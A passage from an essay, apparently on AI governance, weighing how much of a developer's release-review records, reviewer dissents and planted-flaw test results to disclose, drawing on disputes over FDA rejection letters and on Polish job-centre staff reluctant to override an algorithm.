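The board and any embedded evaluators should see the whole record, except for details of planted flaws that are still in use. A regulator would need almost as much to check the developer's counts. The public could get the number of first versions and each outcome, a short description of each material change, the planted-flaw results with their sample sizes, and any conditions that the developer broke.

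Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A reviewer's objection might reveal how to get round a safeguard against biological weapons, and the test results might help a competitor. Small numbers can also identify people. If only two executives make a decision and the developer reports one dissent, their colleagues will easily guess whose it was. The developer could protect dissenters by publishing a single total for several decisions.

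The dispute at the FDA suggests that companies will also fight over redactions. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026), the petitioners complained that the agency had left confidential details in some letters and given companies too little say beforehand. Eva Temkin, an industry lawyer quoted by Eglovitch in *Expert* (2026), argued that FDA regulations usually forbid the agency even to reveal that an unapproved application exists. An AI developer may also want to keep an unreleased model secret. It could publish refusals after a delay and let an outsider decide which redactions are justified.

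Too much secrecy would keep useful information from other developers. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) quotes a researcher who regards failures as "sources of knowledge". If one developer refused a release because a standard test had missed a dangerous ability, other developers that use the same test would want to know.

Reviewers may also be less candid if they know others will read what they write. Temkin, a critic of the policy, said she was already seeing "a lot of retrenchment" from the open discussions companies used to have with the FDA, and more worry about what the minutes would contain. The effect is plausible, since an executive might raise doubts by phone instead of putting them in the file if a lawyer could later read them out in court.

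Logging can discourage reviewers from overriding an algorithm even if nobody publishes the log. When Polish job centers introduced an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, the staff handbook warned that the system recorded every change. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reports that employees rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it. The log would therefore have made staff appear to agree with the algorithm far more often than they did.

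In Poland, overriding the algorithm was riskier for employees than accepting its result. A developer can avoid this by asking reviewers to give reasons for approvals as well as objections, so that agreeing isn't the easy option. It can also exclude reading logs and planted-error results from pay and disciplinary decisions, except in cases of deliberate dishonesty. The Dutch draft advises organizations not to punish reviewers for honest mistakes when they override the algorithm, and the EDPS recommends looking for the cause of a failure rather than a scapegoat.

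Some reviewers may instead become defensive. Executives who expect investigators to trace every later fault back to the person who signed might demand unnecessary tests or refuse sound proposals to protect themselves. In the planted-error tests, their catch rate would rise, but they would also challenge more sound items.
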